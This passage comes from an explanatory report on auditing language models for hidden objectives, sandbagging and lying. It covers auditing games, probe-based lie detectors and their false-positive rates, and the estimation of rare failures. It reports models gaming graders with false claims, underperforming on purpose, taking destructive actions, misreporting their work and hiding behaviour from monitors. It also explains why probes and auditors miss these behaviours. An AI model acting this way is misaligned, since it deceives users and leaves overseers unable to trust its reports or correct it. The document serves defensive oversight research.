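This procedure doesn't reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. In some early attempts, the text became garbled even as the score rose. The researchers prevented this by first training both models on ordinary text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested for a code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The rebuilder did almost as well with the altered descriptions, which is good evidence that the information is in the ordinary meaning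 of the words.

The descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was reading, such as a reference to a historical source that the text never mentions. Claims about general themes are right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring words is more likely to be right than one that appears once. Researchers can check these claims against the text. They have no such check for claims about the model's goals and beliefs, which are mostly what an auditor wants to know about.

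Experiments that change the activation provide indirect evidence that a description captures what the model is using. Given a first line about grabbing a carrot, Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentions rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this description to be about a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, so the description captured something the model was using but probably not all of it.

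Each of these descriptions also takes about 500 tokens, so describing every step of a long task is impractical, and the auditor has to choose which steps to describe.

### Comparing models and retraining a copy

A developer can often compare a new model with an older version or with similar models and look for what is different about it. One method trains a single dictionary of features on two models at once and picks out the features that only one of them uses. Wu and Che extend the comparison by training a dictionary on a panel of four models and measuring how much of a new model's activations it can explain. They then train a second dictionary on the part it can't explain, which should contain whatever is unusual about the new model.

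To test this, Wu and Che planted three odd objectives, such as promoting a fictional brand of dessert, in two models of about 7 billion weights. The planted objective was the top-ranked feature in the second dictionary in all six paired runs. On one of the two models, they also tried an ordinary sparse autoencoder and a two-model comparison, and both failed. The method also found unplanted features that distinguished the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 from the panel. These features were for political text that justifies emergency powers, media suspensions and limits on individual rights. Steering along them changed how the model framed political questions but not its answers on other subjects. Wu and Che acknowledge that the finding depends on the choice of panel. A different set of four models might make other features look unusual.

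The developer can also train a copy of the model, rather than read it, and see how quickly the copy learns. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) assume that a model with a hidden behaviour needs only a little training to show it openly. They train the copy briefly on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but allow only a random 3% to 25% of the trainable weights to change. They then divide the amount of the behaviour that results by the amount that appears when all the trainable weights can change. A ratio near 1 suggests that the behaviour was already there. The restriction is essential because almost any model learns the behaviour if all the weights can change, though none does if too few can.

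Kane and colleagues first tried this on five small models, each of which misbehaved in a different way, but only when its instructions implied that nobody would review the output. One was lazy and processed only some of the items in a list. Ten kinds of trick prompt failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved controls, while limited retraining distinguished all five. Kane and colleagues then removed the controls and tried to match each model to one of the five behaviours. This worked for four models but not for the lazy one, because none of the models learned laziness easily.

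Their method also detected behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that make a version of Qwen claim to have run code it never ran, but no prompts that make it lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights free to change, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The auditor still has to think of the behaviour before writing the examples, although Kane and colleagues found that examples of a related behaviour can be enough. They have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

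### Auditing games

To test any of these tools, researchers need a model whose hidden objective they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced an exercise in which one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and other teams, who don't know what it is, try to identify it.

Their model's objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these mistakes and to hide why it did so. The model also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models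 rather than 47 separate habits.

Of the four teams that investigated, three had access to the model's internals and its training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed. This comparison doesn't show how much seeing the activations helped beyond seeing the training data, because the successful teams all got their answer by finding the invented documents in that data. The fastest team found them with a sparse autoencoder, but Marks and colleagues later showed that a simpler text search would have worked too.

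Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated the two by giving a version of this model to an AI auditing agent. With natural-language descriptions of the activations and no access to the training data, the agent could identify the objective, sometimes because the descriptions directly mentioned the biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help. The descriptions also depended on the layer: those from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits. The researchers knew which layer to use from earlier work, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have.

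A game with one model is weak evidence about tools in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and faking solutions to programming problems. The researchers planted the behaviour in half the models with documents describing it, and in the other half with example conversations showing it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by giving them discreet answers to imitate or by also penalizing confessions, which made the models harder to audit.

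The auditor was again an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The five white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and steering. The best tool was black-box, with a success rate of 58.0%. It removed the usual chat format so that the model continued a text instead, and a second AI system supplied a wide range of opening texts.

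| How the researchers planted and hid the behaviour | White-box tools, on average, compared with chat alone | Best black-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents; discreet answers to imitate | 46.9% against 40.2% | 86.6% |
| Documents; penalties for confessing | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% |
| Conversations; discreet answers to imitate | About the same, near 34% | Modest gain |
| Conversations; penalties for confessing | 3.8 points worse | No tool gained more than 2.1 points |

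The black-box tool's highest scores partly reflect how the researchers trained the models. A model trained on documents about its own secret tends to reproduce such documents when it continues plain text. The tool scored much lower on models trained on conversations. It also needs more control over the model's input than a chat window provides, so the result doesn't mean that an ordinary customer can audit as well as a developer.

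Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an auditor can have good evidence and fail to use it. In models trained to fake solutions to programming problems, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming. The auditing agent then asked general coding questions but never tested for faked solutions. Some tools also produced misleading evidence. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it did not have, and the agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. A more capable auditor might do better with the same tools, and much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 were available by late 2026.

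Human judgement proved valuable in a separate game with models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a researcher two hours and an automated auditing system that tests behaviour. The researcher correctly distinguished three saboteurs from two harmless models. The system's own reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, including statements of intent, but averaging over thousands of conversations obscured this evidence.

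### A game about shirking

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest of these experiments to Holmström's worker, in which some models performed below their ability. The experiment was run at the UK AI Security Institute with partners from Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research organization. "Sandbagging" means that a model conceals what it can do, for instance so that a test for dangerous abilities underestimates it.

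A red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the red team prove that these models still had the ability. The other three did their best, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. The blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, small classifiers that check the activations for one property, in this case deception.

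The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models. Reading transcripts failed because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to copy a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked like those of a model that could do no better. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the team could not tell which warnings to trust.

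In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought both sandbaggers up to their full ability. But this training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. In the end, the team classified two of the five models correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

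A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to find out whether it is sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend training the model on examples from the test itself, which removes the underperformance even if no one has detected it. But the developer needs to have correct answers to train on and to know where the model is underperforming. When the team trained sandbagging models on tests where the models were already doing their best, scores on the other tests did not recover. The experiment used only questions with clear right answers, and underperformance on open-ended work such as research could be harder to notice and correct.

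The red team trained these models directly to underperform, so the models did not reason about whether to do it. A model that decided to sandbag might reveal this in its chain of thought and so be easier to catch, or it might resist retraining. The exercise had one blue team and ten models, including those from an easier practice round, so it cannot provide error rates like those of the alarm in the wage example. It does show that a capable team can fail to recognize shirking even with access to the model's internals.

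### What developers have found in their own models

Developers now use some of these tools on models before release and publish the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview calls it the company's best-aligned model to date by essentially every available measure, but also describes some problematic actions by early internal versions. Anthropic's researchers analysed activations during overly aggressive actions, using features they labelled "transgressive action". They also examined two cases in which the model covered up wrongdoing. In one it had worked around a restriction on its permissions, and in the other it had gained access to the correct answer.

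Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more detail on another case of concealment from the same model's training. The model was asked to write a program without macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line at the top of the program saying it had not. Its written output contained no explanation, but the natural-language descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and presented the false line as a way to mislead the grader.

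Anyone who read the program could see the macro and the false line, so the action was not hidden. Without the descriptions, the line could be a leftover from an earlier draft. But they are only moderately strong evidence of intent, since the describer might have inferred the motive from the program, as a suspicious reader would. The researchers tested a similar case more carefully in Claude Opus 4.6. They told the model that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked for an odd number, and it almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When they edited the description to say that even numbers brought a penalty and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear when they tested it through Anthropic's public service.

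In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals indicates that it is "aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". The card also lists ordinary failures during work at Anthropic: the model claimed to have tested something from end to end when it had not, and another time tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

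Here, "aware" means only that activations associated with breaking rules are present while the model acts, which is evidence that the model represents the action as a violation. These activations do not show what the model is trying to achieve, but measuring them would still help the developer investigate the deleted customer records. An agent that believed the law required the deletion should show no such activity, while an agent that knew it was overstepping might. The developer would correct the first agent's knowledge of the law and the second agent's readiness to break rules.

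### Planted and natural behaviours

All the success rates from auditing games come from behaviours that researchers planted, and natural ones could be harder or easier to find. They could be harder because planting usually involves brief training on one narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of the model's activations, whereas a goal that emerged gradually over the whole of training might leave no such concentrated trace. The invented documents in the game run by Marks and colleagues also gave auditors something definite to find. Natural behaviours could be easier to find because researchers train the models in these games to resist questioning, while a model that picked up a bad habit by accident may have had no training in hiding it.

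The success rates in *AuditBench* may not apply to other models. Every group of models in it has the same 14 behaviours, yet average success across the tools ranged from 51.3% in the easiest group to 22.2% in the hardest, depending only on how the researchers had planted and hidden the behaviours. Nobody knows which group, if any, a naturally misaligned model would resemble.

The tools have had some success with natural behaviour. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of the activations mentioned the foreign language long before the model wrote any of it, as though the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. This led them to suspect that some training examples paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. They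 searched the training data and found such examples. This is some of the best evidence that a reading can reveal a real cause, because the training data is independent of the descriptions.

In that case, though, the strange behaviour was already visible and only its cause was unknown. Qwen's false claims about running code were also known before Kane and colleagues tested for them. Wu and Che found Qwen's political features without such a lead, but those features reflect a tendency in the model's writing rather than a hidden goal. A developer who suspects a particular behaviour, or wants to explain one already seen, can therefore expect more from these tools than one who examines a well-behaved model and finds nothing. Even so, the blue team at the AI Security Institute failed to identify a sandbagging model although it knew it was looking for sandbagging.

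## How much a probe's reading says about one act

The blue team in the sandbagging game could not rely on its probes, because double negatives also triggered them. A developer who attaches a probe to a working agent faces the same problem with every flag. If the probe flags a coding agent's report that all the tests passed, the chance that the agent lied depends on how often the probe is wrong and how often agents lie in such reports.

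### How a probe learns to score a statement

The simplest probe is a weighted sum. Let h be the activation at one word and one layer. The probe's score is

s = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. A higher score means that a lie is more likely, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the score into a probability. To choose w and b, researchers collect activations from statements they have already labelled as lies (y = +1) or as truthful (y = −1), and minimize the average of

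log(1 + e^(−ys))

For a statement with a score of 3, this quantity is 0.05 if the statement is a lie and 3.05 if it is truthful. Training therefore raises the scores of lies and lowers the scores of truthful statements, without changing the language model itself.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes of this kind and three more elaborate kinds. For a model with 397 billion parameters, the simplest probe has about 25,000 parameters and the largest about 7 million. The largest reads six layers and every word of the last exchange together. Both take far less compute to run than a second language model that reads the whole transcript.

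Their training set contains 163,016 conversations, half of which end in a lie. Most come from existing collections of honest and dishonest answers, to which the researchers added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of yes or no. The reply is a lie if it is "no" after an honest answer or "yes" after a dishonest one. A probe that only recognized dishonest-looking conversations would do no better than chance on these examples. To do better, a probe has to relate the last reply to what came before.

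The researchers use a similar question to monitor agents. After each step, software adds "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" to a copy of the conversation. It records the probe's score with "No" filled in as the agent's reply, then with "Yes", and takes the difference. Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out. The question also makes it possible to use a lie detector on unauthorized actions, because such an action is not a lie until the agent denies it.

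The developer picks a threshold and flags every statement that scores above it. Recall is the share of lies that are flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of truthful statements that are flagged. Raising the threshold lowers both. Researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful statement. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

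### What counts as a lie

Hollinsworth and colleagues try to detect "knowing falsehoods" rather than an intention to deceive. The model's last response counts as a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false, given everything earlier in the conversation. Such a statement may still be true, since the model can be mistaken. The definition excludes misleading statements that the model believes.

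The definition requires a way to establish what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any one of three kinds of evidence:

1. **The conversation contains clear evidence.** If a tool has just reported that two tests failed, the agent counts as believing that they failed.
2. **The model gives a different answer when nothing pushes it to lie.** The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions ten times each and kept the questions on which all ten answers agreed. They then added a hint that favoured another answer. A model that switches to the hinted answer counts as still believing the original one.
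3. **Training instilled the belief.** The model performs well on training data that it could not have learned without taking the statement to be true.

Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood contextual when the evidence against it is in the conversation, so anyone who reads the transcript carefully can find the lie. Nearly all of their training data consists of contextual falsehoods, because the labels hold for any competent model. They call a falsehood introspective when the evidence against it is not in the conversation. For example, if a model has a hidden goal and denies having it, nothing in the transcript contradicts the denial.

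### The same denial, once true and once false

The central experiment tests whether a probe trained on contextual falsehoods can detect introspective ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two models trained to pursue different hidden goals and to deny having them. They asked both models about a goal that only one of them had, and both denied it. They removed the models' written reasoning so that the two sets of transcripts had the same structure and a reader could not tell the lies from the honest denials. The probe separated the two with an AUROC of 99.5%, and at one threshold it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

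Since the two models have different weights, a classifier could in principle tell them apart by something unrelated to honesty. The probe had little opportunity to learn such a shortcut, because its training examples included neither model's denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared denials within each of eight models, asking each model about its own goal and about goals it did not have. The results were weaker, with a median AUROC of 90.8% and a median recall of 40% at a 2% false positive rate.

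The developer might not have needed activations for these eight models. The researchers also asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes" as the next word. This method had a median AUROC of 91.3% and a median recall of 39%. Someone who can see a model's output probabilities but not its activations could use it too.

The best result came from a model trained to steer questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only when its instructions identified the user as an enterprise customer. With enterprise customers, the probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials that it had this goal, at a false positive rate of 2%. With free users, for whom the model behaves normally, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials, about as many as false positives alone would produce. The AUROC was 75%. Hollinsworth and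 colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users does not "believe" it has the goal. If so, the denials are true and the probe was right not to flag them. But the reading applies only to the context in which it was taken. A developer who questioned the model only as a free user would find no lie, although the same weights deceive enterprise customers.

The worst result, an AUROC of 63%, came from a model trained to answer mathematics questions wrongly in English but correctly in Spanish. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe flagged only 5% of the model's denials. The researchers argue from further tests that the model does not necessarily believe it has the goal when it denies having it. An activation oracle given the same activations also did worse on this model than on the other seven, and the probe's AUROC rose to 93% once the conversation included an example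 of the hidden behaviour. The researchers also suggest that the wording of the model's reasoning may have made the probe less accurate, since the model tends to write that it is "trained to" underperform rather than that it underperforms.

### Agents with a second task

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on agents doing long computer tasks. In some runs, the agent's instructions included a harmful side task that the user had not asked for. The probes had to distinguish steps after the side task began from earlier steps and from steps in honest runs. For comparison, other language models read the agent's visible actions and rated how suspicious each step was.

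On SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office and technical tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best of these text monitors. On BashArena, a set of system administration tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. These differences are small, but with the threshold set to flag 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than the main text monitor did.

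The comparison favours the probe in two ways. The text monitors did not have access to the agents' reasoning, where the side task might have been easy to see, or to the instruction to carry out the side task. Because that instruction was in the agent's context, a false "No" from the agent was a contextual falsehood, the kind on which the probe had trained. An agent that acquired a bad goal in training would have no such instruction in its context. The hidden-goal models are a better guide to that case, and typical recall on them was 40%.

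### Most flags can be wrong

The best result with the hidden-goal models was 94% recall at a 2% false positive rate. If one statement in 1,000 is a lie, 100,000 statements would include 100 lies, and the probe would flag 94 of them. It would also flag 2% of the 99,900 truthful statements, or 1,998. Of the 2,092 flags, 94 would be correct, or about 4.5%.

The rarity of lies causes this result. A flag is 47 times as likely for a lie as for a truthful statement (94% divided by 2%), so it multiplies the odds of a lie by 47. Odds of 1 to 999 become 47 to 999, which still means that the statement is probably true. If lies are common, the same flag is nearly conclusive:

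| How common lies are | Share of flags that are right, at 94% recall | Share of flags that are right, at 40% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 94% | 87% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 2% |

The false positive rate is 2% throughout. Real rates of lying vary about as widely as this. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, under pressure from conflicting orders, broken files or limits on their searches. Another language model compared each agent's report with the record of its actions. It judged Gemini 3.1 Pro deceptive in 25% of the runs on which it reached a verdict. In one, the agent used up its quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible email. The judge found no deception in 472 runs by Claude Opus 5. If a model never lies, every flag is false,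 however accurate the probe is. The employer in the wage example is in the same position once the pay schedule has made the agent work.

A second probe can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first probe's. If the developer acts only when both probes flag a statement, it still catches 88 of the 100 lies, and the false flags fall from 1,998 to 40. About 69% of the statements flagged by both are lies.

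Copying the model does not provide this independence. An exact copy that processes the same text computes the same activations, apart from rounding, so the same probe gives the same reading and the figure stays at 4.5%. Rewording the text may not help much either, because a probe that reacts to double negatives will do so in many different sentences. Suppose a truthful statement that triggers the probe once has a 50% chance of triggering it again after rewording, while a lie still has a 94% chance. Then only about 8% of the statements flagged both times are lies. To do much better, the developer needs evidence whose errors have different causes, such as a log.

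### A high AUROC with a low recall

Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple probe to detect explicit false claims about an agent's work. Its AUROC was 97.9%, close to the best results of Hollinsworth and colleagues. The probe detected every case at a 5% false positive rate, but only 56.8% of cases at 2% and 18.9% at 1%.

These figures are consistent because the AUROC covers the whole ranking, while a developer who wants few false alarms uses only the very top of it. If most lies score higher than 97% of honest reports but lower than the remaining 3%, the ranking is excellent, but a threshold that flags only 1% of honest reports will miss most of the lies. The estimates are also rough because the test contained only 37 deceptive runs. The probe caught 7 of them at 18.9% recall and 21 at 56.8%.

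Zhang and colleagues measure false positives per turn, which is one step of the agent's work, but measure recall per run. The probe flags 2% of innocent turns, and it flags at least one turn in 56.8% of deceptive runs. Runs in the benchmark last 16 turns on average. If false alarms fell on turns independently, an honest run of that length would have a 28% chance of at least one.

The AUROC suggests that the true figure is much lower. At this threshold the probe misses 43.2% of deceptive runs, and each missed run scores below every honest run that the probe flags. If the probe flags a share p of honest runs, at least 0.432 × p of all pairs of a deceptive and an honest run are in the wrong order. An AUROC of 97.9% means that only 2.1% of pairs are in the wrong order, so p can be at most about 5%, assuming that the AUROC and the threshold refer to the same runs. The false alarms must then be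 concentrated in a few honest runs, which the probe flags repeatedly. This helps a developer who can investigate only a limited number of runs, but a second or third flag in the same run adds little evidence.

Because Gemini's weights are not public, Zhang and colleagues fed transcripts of its runs through a smaller open model and probed that model's activations rather than Gemini's. The probe can therefore only have detected signs of deception that were already in the text. An outsider could use the same method, but it could not distinguish a true denial from a false one if the text were identical.

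### Whether anyone has real examples

These error rates depend on correct labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack reliable examples of strategic deception, the behaviour that matters most. Strategic deception means systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Without reliable examples, nobody can measure how often a detector would catch strategic deception.

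Their argument starts from the possibility that deceptive behaviour is only a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or it may have learned only that whining opens doors. To find out, one would have to see whether the dog gives up when its owner is plainly sceptical. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice has probably learned only a reflex.

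A model may also say something false because it is playing a role. One widely used honesty test casts the model as a secret service agent answering the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a thriller scene, including descriptions of its own posture. Its false assurance would count as dishonest on this test, but a novelist does not deceive readers by writing a character who lies.

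Instructions can change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to this identity under most questioning. It did not keep to it in the same way when they told it to pretend to be Qwen, so its claim in the first case may have been sincere.

Hollinsworth and colleagues reply that they need to know only whether a model asserts something it believes to be false, not whether it intends to deceive. They say this avoids many but not all of the problems. Smith and colleagues had already considered this option and thought it promising, since anything that detects knowing falsehoods would also catch strategic deception that relies on them. But they also expected similar difficulties, because the researcher still has to establish what the model believes, and role-play complicates that too.

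The reply is convincing for contextual falsehoods. If a tool reports that tests failed and the agent tells the user that they passed, the label is sound whatever the agent was trying to achieve, and a developer would want to know about it. The reply is weaker for hidden goals, where the labels assume that training had its intended effect. Smith and colleagues warn that researchers cannot assume a model believes what they trained it to believe. The model that underperforms at mathematics may be an example. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute the probe's poor result partly to a missing belief, and their evidence is reasonable. But if a detector's failures can be explained as errors in the labels, its successes also become harder to interpret.

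Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only lies about hidden goals that a separate monitor could recognize from the model's written reasoning. They removed this reasoning before applying the probe, so the probe did not rely on it, but the 94% and 40% recall figures still describe only lies that the models had spelled out in writing. A model that lied without writing the truth down might be harder to catch, and this is difficult to test because such lies are hard to label.

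### Role-play and other things a probe can learn

Even with correct labels, a probe may learn to detect something that merely accompanies lying in its training examples. To test for this, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and an astronomer who follows Ptolemy. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fit the character.

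The researchers tried eight earlier probes, and most seemed to work on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs between 86% and 94%. But every false answer, and no true one, came with instructions to play a character, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the instructions. They then placed true and false answers after the same instructions. One probe's AUROC fell from 90% to 33%, meaning it usually gave a true answer a higher score for lying than a false one.

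Several probes had apparently learned to detect disobedience. Models are trained to be honest, so a lie usually breaks a rule, but when a model is told to play a flat-earther, telling the truth breaks one. In a simpler test, the researchers asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. Nearly all the probes gave the correct answer a higher dishonesty score. When von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples that included orders to give false answers, it reached an AUROC of 97.6% on the role-play test. Such training may not fully solve the problem, since on another model one of the older probes passed all three of their tests for such confusions and still failed badly at role-play.

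Deception may also not be a single thing that one probe can detect. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on many descriptions of dishonesty, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested them on ten sets of examples. The best all-round probe had an average AUROC of 72.1%. Choosing the best probe for each set after seeing the results raised the average to 79.7%, so a developer who knows which kind of deception to expect can do better. The low scores may partly reflect the small training sets and the size of the model, which had 9 billion weights. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that more varied examples of lying help little once the training set is large, but that more examples and larger models both help considerably.

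A lie detector, however much data it is trained on, will not respond to a model that believes what it says, such as the agent that deleted a customer's records because it misread the law. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) finds more generally that a model that rationalizes its conduct shows less inner conflict for a probe to detect.

### What kind of signal this is

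A probe meets Holmström's condition for a useful signal because it can give different scores to two models that write the same denial, which adds information that the visible text lacks. This is closest to what Arrow calls hidden information, since the developer can already see the statement and the score is some evidence of whether the model took it to be true. The score becomes evidence about a hidden action only when combined with a follow-up question about the model's conduct.

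A probe also reacts to chance features of the text, so it is more like the alarm in the wage example than the monitor that Harris and Raviv assumed. An alarm with the probe's median recall (40%) and median false positive rate (2%) would bring the average wage to 144.25, compared with 144.42 for the original alarm and 148 for none. But at the same rates, only 2% of flags are right when one statement in 1,000 is a lie. The wage depends on how much more likely a flag is when the agent shirks, here 20 times, and not on how common shirking is. A signal can therefore be nearly as good as full observation for setting incentives and still be poor grounds for accusing anyone of a particular act.

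The low wage assumes an agent that knows about the alarm, cares about the penalty and cannot evade detection. A deployed model with fixed weights does not work for a wage, and a developer who uses a lie detector in training instead may teach the model to evade it. Holmström's rule, to investigate only when there is a reason to, applies more directly to a model already in use. In the example with 100,000 statements, a developer who reads the log behind every flag reads about 2% of the logs, including those for 94 of the 100 lies. If the agent claimed to have run tests that it never ran, the developer can see this in the log. If the agent denied having a hidden goal, the log contains only the denial, so the developer still knows only that the flagged denial has a 4.5% chance of being a lie.

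## Running copies to learn a policy

If a developer cannot tell from one reading whether an agent lied, the developer can run a thousand copies of the agent in the same situation and count how many misbehave. The developer can also give each copy a different task of the same kind. Because the copies have the same weights, each run is a new sample from the same policy.

Suppose a coding agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a serious mistake. If it fails each task with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of passing n tasks in a row is (1 − p)^n. When p is 3/n, this chance is about e^(−3), or 5%. An agent with a higher failure rate would fail at least one task more than 95% of the time, so statisticians use 3/n as the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate. For 1,000 tasks, that limit is 0.3%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch,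 Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons to apply this rule whenever a report on an operation lists no complications.

After 1,000 clean tests the limit is 0.3%, so the agent could still fail 30 times in 10,000 uses. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would occur over 2,500 times a day, and the developer would need three million clean tests to bring the limit down to one in a million. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the developer recognises a failure when one occurs.

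### Failures too rare to appear in tests

A single run of each test can make a model look much safer than it is. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests in plain wording. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most probable next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For the most cautious model, Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

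Few developers can generate 10,000 answers to every request, so Angell and colleagues use a method called importance sampling. They steer the model's activations to make an unsafe version of it, collect harmful answers from that version, and correct for how much more often it produces them. Suppose the real model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it once in 10. About 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version would be harmful. Each is 1,000 times as likely there as in the real model, so it counts as 1/1,000 of an answer, and the estimate is 50 × (1/1,000) ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the 500 answers came from the real model, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful. Angell and colleagues' estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. This version of the method requires steering, so only someone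 with the weights can use it.

Liu and colleagues estimate how often a model gives harmful answers without making an unsafe version of it. Their method pauses many half-written answers, uses the model's activations to group them by how likely they seem to end in harm, and makes extra copies of those in the rare groups that seem more likely to. It gives each copy a smaller weight so that the estimate is still right on average. Without such a method, they say, estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 may take about a million answers.

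Each estimate applies to only one input, and small changes to that input can greatly alter the probability. Angell and colleagues asked another model to reword the requests without trying to trick anyone. A request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, but one of its 25 rewordings had a 19% chance. Searching for inputs that trigger a behaviour can also fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that, for the rarest behaviours, one search method often finds no such input and so returns an estimate of zero.

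In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small sample of inputs to predict how likely misbehaviour is on the worst input in a much larger set. They measure the probability of misbehaviour on each sampled input, then track how the highest probabilities grow with sample size. If p is the probability that only one input in n reaches, the logarithm of −ln p tends to fall linearly with the logarithm of n. In an invented example where −ln p halves each time n grows tenfold, one input in 10 might reach 0.03%, one in 100 would reach 2%, and one in 1,000 would reach 14%. The line predicts that one in 10,000 will reach 37%. A developer who ran 100 inputs once each would probably see nothing wrong, but could still forecast the 37% from the measured probabilities.

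Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. When they used 900 inputs to forecast the worst of 90,000 attempts to obtain dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They assume that the later inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, which would not hold if people changed their approach to get around a model's safeguards.

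### A system that chooses how often to misbehave

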